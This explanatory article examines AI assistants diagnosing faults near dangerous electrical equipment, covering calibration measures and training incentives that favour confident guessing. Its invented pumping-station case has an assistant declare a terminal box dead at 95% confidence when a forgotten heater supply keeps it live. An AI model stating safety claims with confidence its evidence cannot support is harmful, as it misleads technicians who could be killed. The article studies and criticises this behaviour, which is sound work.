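# AI Fault Diagnosis Near Safety-Critical Equipment, and How to Know When the AI Is Confidently Wrong

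## AI diagnosis near dangerous equipment, and what it means to be confidently wrong

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine or circuit has stopped working as designed. Engineers have written programs to help with it since at least the 1980s. More recently, technicians and operators have begun to consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, which can answer questions about a pump, a turbine or a switchboard in ordinary language. Some of this equipment is safety-critical, meaning that its failure or misuse can kill, injure or cause serious damage. A wrong diagnosis there may only waste an afternoon, or it may lead someone to touch a live conductor. Because an LLM can phrase a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, users need to decide which kinds of advice they can safely take from it and find a way to tell that a confident answer is false before anyone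 acts on it.

### A tripped motor feeder

In an invented but ordinary case, the motor feeder to one pump at a pumping station has tripped. A motor feeder is the circuit that carries power from a switchboard to one motor, and a circuit breaker protects it by opening, or "tripping", when too much current flows. The technician on shift gives an AI assistant the pump's model number and the overcurrent flag on the breaker, and asks what caused the trip and whether it is safe to open the motor's terminal box.

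The assistant says it is 95% sure that the insulation in the motor winding has failed, and adds that the box is dead because the breaker has tripped. The diagnosis may well be right, but nothing the technician typed supports the claim about the box. Many large motors contain a small heater that keeps damp out while the motor is idle. At this station, somebody wired the heater from a different switchboard years ago and never updated the drawings. The pump's breaker doesn't cut power to the heater, so two terminals in the box are still at mains voltage.

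Accidents like this are common. HSE's *Electricity at work* (2013), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, attributes most electrical accidents to people working on or near equipment that they think is dead but is live, or that they know is live but lack the training, tools or precautions to work on safely. HSE adds that accidents often happen during fault-finding after a breakdown, when pressure to get the plant running leads people to take risks. This is also when a technician would turn to an AI assistant. In the United States, ESFI's *Workplace Electrical Fatalities 2011–2024* (2026), a summary from an electrical safety foundation, attributes 19.3% of workplace electrical deaths to "unexpected contact with electricity", second only to contact with overhead lines. Forgotten second supplies account for a small part of the deaths. *Understanding and Preventing Workplace Electrical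 Fatalities*, published by Workplace Material Handling & Safety, includes a breakdown that attributes four deaths to "two or more sources" and two to backfeed, which is voltage that reaches a circuit from an unexpected direction. These counts are small, but they show that the hazard in the heater example does kill people.

Here, equipment is "energised" if it is connected to a source of electricity or holds stored charge, so that it can give a shock or an arc. HSE calls these conditions "live" and "charged" respectively, and either can kill. "Proving dead" means testing a conductor with a checked instrument, before touching it, to confirm that no voltage is present.

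### Four kinds of help

An assistant can do four jobs for this technician. It can find a document, such as the wiring diagram or the page of the breaker manual that explains the flag. It can also rank possible faults, propose the next measurement, or declare equipment safe, as it did when it called the terminal box dead.

If the AI finds the wrong document, it usually does little harm, because the technician can see that the diagram belongs to another pump. If it ranks the possible faults wrongly, the technician can waste an hour testing a healthy winding when the cable is at fault. Proposing a measurement carries some physical risk, since some measurements require working near live parts. The AI should therefore consider safety as well as information when choosing a test, and HSE points out that dead tests are often as effective as live ones.

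Declaring a circuit safe is different in kind from ranking possible faults. After a bad ranking, the technician still has to isolate the circuit and test it, so at least one check remains between the mistake and an injury. A declaration that the box is de-energized replaces that check, and the technician's next step is to reach inside.

The assistant had a typed message, a manual and perhaps a set of drawings, and all of these would look the same whether or not the heater had its own supply. This evidence could neither confirm nor refute the claim that "the box is dead", and a far more capable model with the same inputs would be in the same position. HSE similarly says that workers should never assume that a label is correct and start work before proving the circuit dead.

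Workers can settle whether a circuit is dead with a physical procedure. HSE's sequence is to identify the equipment, disconnect it from every source, discharge anything that stores charge, lock the switches off, and only then test the conductors, all of them if there is more than one supply. Workers test the voltage detector before and after use, because a broken detector gives the same reading as a dead conductor. For this job on low-voltage systems, HSE recommends against ordinary multimeters, because someone can set them to the wrong function, and against non-contact "volt sticks". In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) sets a similar rule. It requires a qualified person to test the parts to which employees will be exposed, and to check for induced voltage and backfeed, even if everyone is sure the circuit is off. Everyone must treat the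 circuit as energised until somebody has locked or tagged it.

Manufacturers sell permanently mounted absence-of-voltage testers that confirm a circuit is dead before anyone opens the enclosure. According to Electrical Business' *Absence of voltage testing*, such a tester must be listed for that purpose, must test every conductor against the others and against ground, and must prove itself on a known voltage source before and after the test. An LLM could relay the tester's measurement, but if it infers that a circuit is dead because it tripped, that conclusion is not based on a voltage measurement.

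An assistant can say "Treat the box as energised until you have proved it dead" every time, because the check takes only a few minutes. Telling the user that the box is dead before they have proved it is dangerous.

An AI's ranking of likely faults can also be mistaken for a judgement that equipment is safe. In a letter interpreting the US rule on tripped breakers, OSHA (2001), the federal workplace safety agency, confirmed that nobody may manually re-energise a circuit until someone has determined that this is safe. However, no examination is necessary if the design of the circuit and its protective devices shows that an overload tripped the breaker, and not a fault. Even an unqualified employee may then reset the breaker once if this exposes them to no parts above 50 volts. An assistant that answers "overload, 95%" has only ranked causes, but because the rule treats overloads differently,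 a technician in a hurry can easily read that answer as permission to switch back on.

### How a diagnosis proceeds

Diagnosis begins with a symptom, a difference between what the equipment does and what it should do. For example, a pump has stopped and its breaker shows overcurrent. Several faults could explain this: a jammed impeller that overloads the motor, failed insulation in the winding, a damaged cable, or a breaker that trips too readily. All four fit every reading so far, so they form what engineers call an ambiguity group. The next test should split the group. With the circuit isolated and proved dead, the technician can disconnect the cable at the motor and measure the insulation resistance of the cable and motor separately. A low reading on one of them points to the fault.

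de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, turned this procedure into an algorithm. Their worked example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders in which one output reads 10 where the design predicts 12, while the other reads a correct 12. From those two readings the program derives four minimal explanations: one particular adder has failed, or one particular multiplier, or either of two pairs of components. It then recommends measuring the value between the suspect multiplier and the suspect adder, because this is the only reading that separates the two likely single faults. In general it picks the measurement that leaves the least expected uncertainty (entropy) about which candidate is true, given each component's prior chance of failure.

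De Kleer and Williams assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the device and that a quantity keeps its value once measured. Neither assumption holds at the pumping station. Unless the switch is locked, a colleague could start a standby generator after a zero reading at ten o'clock, so the reading is not reliable evidence at half past. Their algorithm also minimises the number of measurements without accounting for the danger of taking one.

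Confirmation follows repair and is the only step that shows whether the diagnosis was right, but technicians tend to skimp on it. A successful repair does not always confirm the diagnosis. If a technician replaces the whole motor and the pump runs, the fault may have been in the winding or in a loose connection in the terminal box that was removed with the old motor. This makes an assistant's confidence much harder to score, because scoring requires knowing whether each diagnosis was right, and a maintenance log may record only that the pump runs again.

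Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, found that technicians trained in an explicit, structured method of troubleshooting solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and in less time. An AI assistant that jumps from a symptom to a named cause skips the structured troubleshooting that produced this improvement.

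### What sort of AI is answering

"AI diagnosis" covers several technologies, and their confidence means different things.

Rule-based systems lead the user through logic trees written by experts. Case-based reasoning, a related method, looks for similar past repairs. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues note in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* that people can audit both fairly easily, but both perform poorly on faults outside their rules or records.

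Physics-based diagnosis compares readings with equations for a healthy plant. Nuclear Engineering International describes one such tool, PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It writes each physical relation as an equation between sensor readings. The difference between the two sides, called the residual, should be zero apart from noise, and each fault in the tool's model produces its own pattern of residuals. In a trial on a liquid-sodium loop, operators added a false 10°C to the output of one thermocouple. About a minute later, several residuals moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only one fault, in that thermocouple. The LLM GPT-4 then explained the result to the operator and answered questions, but the diagnosis came from the equations. The match ruled out only the other faults in the model, not everything else that could go wrong. *A Trustworthy Industrial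 Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) notes that a precise physical model is often very hard to build for plants whose mechanisms are complex or poorly understood.

Classifiers trained on sensor data do not use the equations. They learn from labelled recordings, such as the vibration of good and damaged bearings, and assign a probability to each fault on a fixed list. If "second supply" is not on the list, the classifier cannot identify one and will spread its probability over the faults that are listed. This narrowness does protect the user in one respect, because nobody can ask a bearing classifier whether a terminal box is safe to open.

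LLMs are appealing because they accept any question, but this also lets them declare equipment safe, which older diagnostic tools could not do. Engineers have begun to place LLMs above specialist tools, so that one system reads the classifier's output, the manual and the technician's note together. This combination can be less accurate than its best component alone. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven LLMs on 150 simulated faults in a chemical plant. The LLMs alone named the right fault 64.67% of the time, and a simple statistical classifier alone did so 83.33% of the time. When the LLMs also saw the classifier's answer, they reached 77.43%. Their most common failure was to ignore a correct classifier, which happened in 140 of the 295 cases where it could have corrected the LLM. A technician who saw only the LLM's final paragraph would not know that the classifier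 had the better answer.

### Measuring confidence

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), people can read an LLM's confidence in at least three places: the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text, the number it gives when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree. The technician at the pumping station sees only text, so stated confidence matters most there, meaning the probability or wording the system uses to express its confidence.

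Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Among all diagnoses stated at 70%, a calibrated assistant gets 70% right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and averages the gaps by group size:

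ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

The Brier score works answer by answer. With pᵢ for the stated probability and yᵢ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), over N answers,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. It rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. ECE lacks this property. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a system that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, although its confidence gives no hint which answers are wrong.

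Discrimination is how well an assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, an assistant can discriminate perfectly even if every confidence it states is far too high.

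Now suppose an assistant has made 1,000 diagnoses, and that technicians have confirmed the true cause each time. The figures are invented.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% | 37 |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% | 84 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 74% | 171 |

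Only the top group, which holds 40% of the answers, has a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The gap is five percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The Brier score is 171/1,000 = 0.171. The assistant has made 40 confident errors, meaning wrong answers stated at 95% confidence, even though many buyers would be happy with an ECE of 0.02. These errors make up one in ten of the answers a technician has most reason to trust.

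The Brier score can be split into three parts. The squared calibration gap is 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001. The uncertainty of the task itself is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924, which is also the score of a system that always says 74%. Resolution, which measures how far each group's accuracy departs from the overall 74%, is 0.0224 and is subtracted because it improves the score. The total is 0.001 + 0.1924 − 0.0224 = 0.171. Varying its confidence between 95%, 70% and 50% therefore makes the assistant's score only about a tenth better than a constant guess of 74%, and its AUROC is a middling 0.71.

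Real confidence signals show the same split. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.036 and a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had an ECE of 0.043. That difference is within statistical noise, and the pooled figures come from partly different sets of questions, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution. A purchaser comparing the two on ECE alone would have missed the difference in resolution. Often purchasers don't even have an ECE to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that none of the public reports for nine recent model families gave calibration. Independent tests of current models exist, but their results are mixed.

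None of these measures reflects how much harm an error could do. If the assistant is 95% confident in a wrong guess, the guess adds 0.9025 to the sum of squares whether it concerns a worn bearing or a live terminal.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose that in 20 of the 400 diagnoses stated at 95% confidence, the equipment has an unexpected second supply, like the heater circuit at the pumping station. Voltage appears where the drawings show there should be none, the assistant gives its usual explanation, and 15 of the 20 diagnoses are wrong. The assistant's accuracy in this group is 25%, despite its stated confidence of 95%.

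The summary figures don't change, because the 40 errors already included these 15. The assistant was right in 355 of the other 380 cases, or 93.4%, so its "95%" is close to accurate for ordinary equipment. If it had said 25% on the twenty bad cases, the overall Brier score would have fallen only from 0.171 to 0.161. These cases have little effect on the score because they make up only 2% of the work, but they are the ones in which a person is most likely to be near a conductor they believe is dead.

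Statisticians call this grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a cancer-risk classifier that gives a set of people a probability of 0.6. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated, even if everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does. The paper shows that the amount by which a score such as Brier is expected to exceed its irreducible minimum is the sum of a calibration loss and a grouping loss, and that ordinary calibration measures capture only the calibration loss. In the invented record, splitting off the second-supply cases reveals a grouping loss of about 0.009, about nine times the calibration loss of 0.001. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reported a substantial grouping loss in the confidence scores of LLMs, so the effect is not limited to image and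 text classifiers.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that a tester can't compute the full figure directly, because it depends on the true probability for each case, which is unknown. The tester can only divide the cases into regions, compare accuracy across them, and obtain a lower bound. How close that bound is to the full figure depends on how the cases are divided. Sorting the 400 cases by pump model or by shift might show almost nothing. Sorting them by the number of supplies would expose the problem, but only if somebody had recorded that number, and in these twenty cases nobody expected the second supply.

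## Theory: why a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy

In the invented record, the assistant stated 95% confidence in twenty cases where the equipment had an unexpected second supply, but it was right in only five. Four separate causes can produce such a gap between confidence and accuracy. Developers may have trained and graded the model in ways that favour guessing, or used rewards that inflate its confidence. The evidence may not contain the answer. The case may also differ from those the model learned from, sometimes because a reading or a document is false. Better training can reduce the guessing and the inflated confidence, but it can't provide a measurement that nobody took.

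### Training and grading

Developers build an LLM in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The result is called a "base model". During post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully and make fewer errors.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining should produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every training document is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule lets anyone work out, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are of birthdays that appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the mentions in further text of the same kind will be of birthdays the model has never seen. A model that predicts text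 well must reserve about that much probability for unseen birthdays. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability lands on false statements. In short,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

where the small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts.

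"Calibration" here means that the model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A base model may give each of many dates a small probability, which fairly reflects its uncertainty, and then output one of them in a sentence that expresses no doubt.

The proof doesn't cover facts that recur in the training text or that follow from a rule, as in arithmetic. It therefore doesn't apply to Ohm's law, but it does apply to the torque setting for a discontinued valve, printed in one scanned manual. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for errors that a model could check against a document in front of it, so if the assistant has the manual open and misquotes the setting, the theorem doesn't explain the error.

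A further limit matters more at the pumping station. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines a "fact" as a statement the source documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth. An assistant that accurately repeats the station's outdated drawing isn't hallucinating in this sense, even though the terminals are live.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared generating a statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one treats statements above a certain probability as valid, and its errors on the two tasks obey

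generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

If a birthday is absent from the training text, a model has nothing to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its sorting of dates into right and wrong is then little better than chance, and because the bound is about twice the sorting error, a 50% sorting error means the model gives a wrong date nearly every time. The bound applies only to models that are still calibrated in the base-model sense. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else.

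Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common grading methods discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded this way and the tenth gave only partial credit for uncertainty. A search tool doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

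According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), guessing on a multiple-choice test scores better than abstaining, even for a model with no knowledge at all. On an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer. Picking a cause from a short list of faults is much closer to the multiple-choice case.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper by the same group, shows how this affects comparisons between models. On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The group also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With Google's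 Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The mathematics shows how a test-taker should behave under this grading, but not how strongly benchmark scores influence the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with these scores in mind, but they don't measure the effect.

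Their remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with chance p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

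Under the t = 0.9 rule, the assistant in the invented record would still give all 400 answers that it states with 95% confidence. Its 360 right answers earn 360 points and its 40 wrong answers lose 360, so it scores zero, the same as if it had not answered. It gains 130 points on the 380 ordinary cases and loses 130 on the 20 second-supply cases. The penalty makes the overconfidence visible in the score, but an assistant that overestimates its chance of being right will keep answering until training corrects the estimate.

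For a claim such as "the box is dead", the penalty for being wrong should reflect the harm. If touching a live terminal is 9,999 times as bad as spending a few minutes on a voltage test, the confidence threshold for making the claim is 0.9999. A typed message and a breaker flag can't justify that much confidence.

In two experiments, stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt did not make models cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in each question they gave to four leading models of late 2025. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on mathematics, medical and science questions and found that they typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with a stated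 penalty of 100. The experiments used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why the results differ. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

### Rewards that inflate confidence

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised training, by contrast, the model imitates recorded answers. Suppose 100 service records describe the same symptom, and the cause was a damaged cable in 70 and a failed winding in 30.

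Suppose a fault has two possible causes, and the cable is the recorded cause in 70% of cases. In supervised training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded cause. If the model gives the cable probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, the cable's frequency in the records. If training instead gives the model one point each time it names the right cause, and it names the cable with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is then to name the cable every time, with complete confidence, and be wrong in 30% of cases.

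In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) gave this explanation in general form and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained copies of the model on the same data from seven tasks, by supervised training and by two reward-like methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a question against each other, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured confidence using the model's internal probabilities.

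| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The supervised copy is clearly the best calibrated, so the experiment mainly demonstrates that supervised training can repair an overconfident model. It is weaker evidence that rewards caused the overconfidence, because the released model had already been through reinforcement learning, and more of it slightly lowered the model's ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the confidence any more informative. The nearly unchanged AUROC is consistent with that explanation.

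Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B as it was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper also gives a proof that the best policy under right-or-wrong rewards puts all its probability on a single correct answer. The proof claims slightly too much, since a model that spread its probability over several correct answers would score just as well. But these rewards do push a model toward certainty when the evidence leaves the outcome uncertain, as in the 70/30 example.

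A chart that Kalai and Vempala reproduce from OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse after it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO were on average 3% more accurate than those with supervised training, but most of their confidence values stayed close to 1. The untrained models' confidence values were almost the same, so here too the evidence that reinforcement learning failed to fix overconfidence is clearer than the evidence that it caused it.

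Rewards based on human preferences add another bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference.

One remedy is to score the stated confidence as well as the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives a common version, in which z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence:

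reward = z − (c − z)²

The subtracted term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so the average reward is again highest when c equals q, the true chance of being right. That maximum is q², so becoming more accurate still raises the average reward, and overstating confidence does not. In practice, however, training can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% is right.

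Training a model with a reward that scores its confidence can also lower its accuracy. In tests by Ma and colleagues on a 2024 mathematics competition, this kind of reward cut overconfidence from 0.510 to 0.214, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Their explanation is that in an overconfident model whose confidence and correctness tend to rise together, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, and a step that lowers confidence makes right answers less likely. They instead had the model finish its answer before stating its confidence, and used one reward to adjust only the answer and another to adjust only the confidence. On the same competition, this gave 41.6% accuracy with overconfidence of 0.212, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

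Other remedies reward abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with the penalty rule itself. On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the model abstained on 34% of the problems. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded expressions of uncertainty as much as right answers. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of science questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. With that reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by always expressing uncertainty, so the method depends on training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards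 for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Nearly all of these methods need questions with known right answers. Mathematics has thousands of them, but a maintenance log that records only that the pump runs again doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right. Caution that a model learns on competition problems may also not carry over to switchgear.

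### Evidence that leaves several faults possible

Even if a model were well trained and never misstated its confidence, some readings would still fit more than one fault. Model-based diagnosis, which compares how equipment behaves with a description of how it should behave, formalises this ambiguity. Reiter and, separately, de Kleer and Williams published its foundations in 1987.

*Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues) explains Reiter's central idea, the conflict, which is a set of components that can't all be working, given the readings. A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that includes at least one member of every conflict. It is minimal if removing any component would leave some conflict unexplained.

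The four minimal explanations of de Kleer and Williams's circuit come from its conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be healthy. Adder A1 sums the outputs of multipliers M1 and M2, and A2 sums those of M2 and M3. A1 gives 10 instead of 12, while A2 correctly gives 12. If M1, M2 and A1 were all healthy, A1 would give 12, so at least one of them is faulty. M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be healthy either, though this is less obvious. If they were, the correct output from A2 would mean that M2 was supplying the right value, and A1 would again give 12. Only four minimal sets of faults include a component from each conflict, and reasoning from these readings alone cannot rule any of them out: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, or M2 with A2.

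Under the same theory, engineers can detect a fault if it disturbs at least one of the consistency checks that their sensors make possible. They can isolate it from a second fault if some check responds to the first but not the second. Faults that no available check separates stay in the same ambiguity group, and engineers then have to decide which measurement to take next.

Suppose the pump's breaker has tripped on overcurrent and three explanations remain: a seized bearing (probability 0.5), a shorted winding (0.3) and a faulty current transformer (0.2). The current transformer is the sensor that tells the breaker's protection how much current is flowing, and a faulty one can report a surge that never happened. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

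−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.49 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A perfect test for one of the faults gives a yes or a no, and its expected value is the entropy of that answer. For the winding, the answer is yes with probability 0.3, which is worth 0.88 bits.

| Perfect test for | Expected gain | Uncertainty left | What the technician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
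| Seized bearing | 1.00 bits | 0.49 bits | Lock off the motor and try to turn the shaft |
| Shorted winding | 0.88 bits | 0.60 bits | Isolate the motor, open the terminal box, prove it dead and test the winding |
| Faulty current transformer | 0.72 bits | 0.76 bits | Compare the breaker's record with that of a separate meter upstream |

De Kleer and Williams's rule, which ranks tests only by how informative they are, would pick the bearing test. If the shaft turns freely, the obvious next step is the winding test, which takes the technician to the box with the live heater terminals. Comparing two stored records is the least informative choice, but it doesn't bring anyone near a conductor. A sensible assistant would probably suggest that comparison first, and would make safe isolation part of the winding test rather than assume someone else had already done it.

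These figures also depend on the list of faults being complete. With an incomplete list, the assistant can reason correctly by elimination and still be confidently wrong. If tests rule out the bearing and the winding, the probability of a current transformer fault rises to 100%, even if the real cause is a damaged cable that nobody listed. If the assistant had set aside 5% for "something else" and scaled down the other three probabilities, the same two results would leave the current transformer at 79% and "something else" at 21%.

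Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025), in *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, make the same complaint about methods that list failure events in advance, because such lists are invariably incomplete and a system may fail to diagnose a sequence that its designers didn't foresee. They instead model what each part of the plant is supposed to do, so a loss of flow counts as a failure whatever caused it. They used an LLM to build the model from system documents and tested the approach on a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system. This helps with unforeseen combinations of faults, but the model will still lack any wire that the documents leave out.

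### Claims that no model could verify

The heater's unrecorded second supply is an extreme case of missing evidence. Bayes' rule shows what this does to any reasoner:

odds of a second supply after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence with a second supply ÷ chance of this evidence without one)

The pump's model number, the overcurrent flag and the drawing would all be the same in either case. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds don't change, however capable the model is. Details such as the age of the site or a history of undocumented changes might shift the starting odds a little, but they aren't enough to establish how this particular heater is wired.

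In the invented record, 5% of the high-confidence cases had a second supply. An assistant given this rate could say "95% likely to be dead" in every such case and be perfectly calibrated, but one box in twenty would still be live. The assistant doesn't have the evidence to verify that a particular box is dead.

Kalai and colleagues leave such cases outside their theory. They define an error by the question and the answer alone, and list "hidden context" as a possible later addition. Their 2026 paper adds that some real-world questions will remain unanswerable, however much search and scaling improve. The assistant therefore needs to recognise the type of claim as well as estimate its probability. For example, a technician needs to measure whether a conductor is dead, even when it seems very likely to be.

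### New equipment and false inputs

A model that is well calibrated in testing can also lose that calibration when it meets a different mix of cases, a problem called distribution shift. This can happen even with ordinary machines. If unexpected second supplies made up 20% of the high-confidence cases at an older site, instead of 5%, the accuracy of the assistant's "95%" answers would drop from 90% to about 80%, even if it performed just as before on each type of case.

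Equipment that resembles a model's training examples can be riskier to diagnose than equipment that looks unfamiliar. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may wrongly answer "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because the question is unlikely to appear in training data. Ma and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make such errors confident. A model's probabilities change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty about a training example extends to similar inputs, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, two versions of a breaker might differ by one letter in the model number and use the same flag for different faults. An assistant that has learned the older version well could be almost certain of a wrong diagnosis for the newer one. Ma and colleagues mention the mechanism only briefly and didn't test it on equipment.

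*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a small example from another field. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest had written the most formal answer. Three of the models performed at or near chance while stating average confidence of 73% to 88%. But Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with average confidence of only 67%, so misleading surface cues don't make every model overconfident. Three short texts are too few to show how often confidence differs from accuracy.

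Sensors can shift too. A pressure gauge that drifts slowly still gives believable readings, so an assistant that receives only those readings may very confidently diagnose a worn pump when the pump is fine. Software that checks readings against physics can catch the drift only if another measurement constrains the same quantity. Even then, it can't catch the drift if the two gauges drift together because they were calibrated against the same bad reference. Retraining on recent data can make the problem worse, because the model may learn the drifted readings as normal.

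Falsified readings and documents can also make an assistant confidently wrong, and someone may have chosen them to look right. Comparing a false reading with an independent one can expose it if the two disagree. But if every record the assistant sees agrees with the false account, it has the same evidence it would have if the account were true, so it will be just as confident. Asking the assistant whether it is sure adds no information about the source. It helps to take a measurement that doesn't pass through the suspect gauge, network or document.

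## Statistics: what can be guaranteed, and how much testing it takes

An independent measurement takes time, and a technician who has had months of good advice from an assistant may wonder whether to go on measuring. Skipping a check makes sense only if the expected harm from a wrong claim is smaller than the cost of the check:

chance of error × harm < cost of the check

Suppose proving a terminal box dead costs 20 in working time and touching a live terminal costs 2,000,000, in whatever currency. The technician should then skip the test only if the assistant's claim that the box is dead is wrong less than once in 100,000 times (20 ÷ 2,000,000). If the assistant is right about dead circuits 99.9% of the time, relying on it would save 20 per job but lose an average of 2,000 per job.

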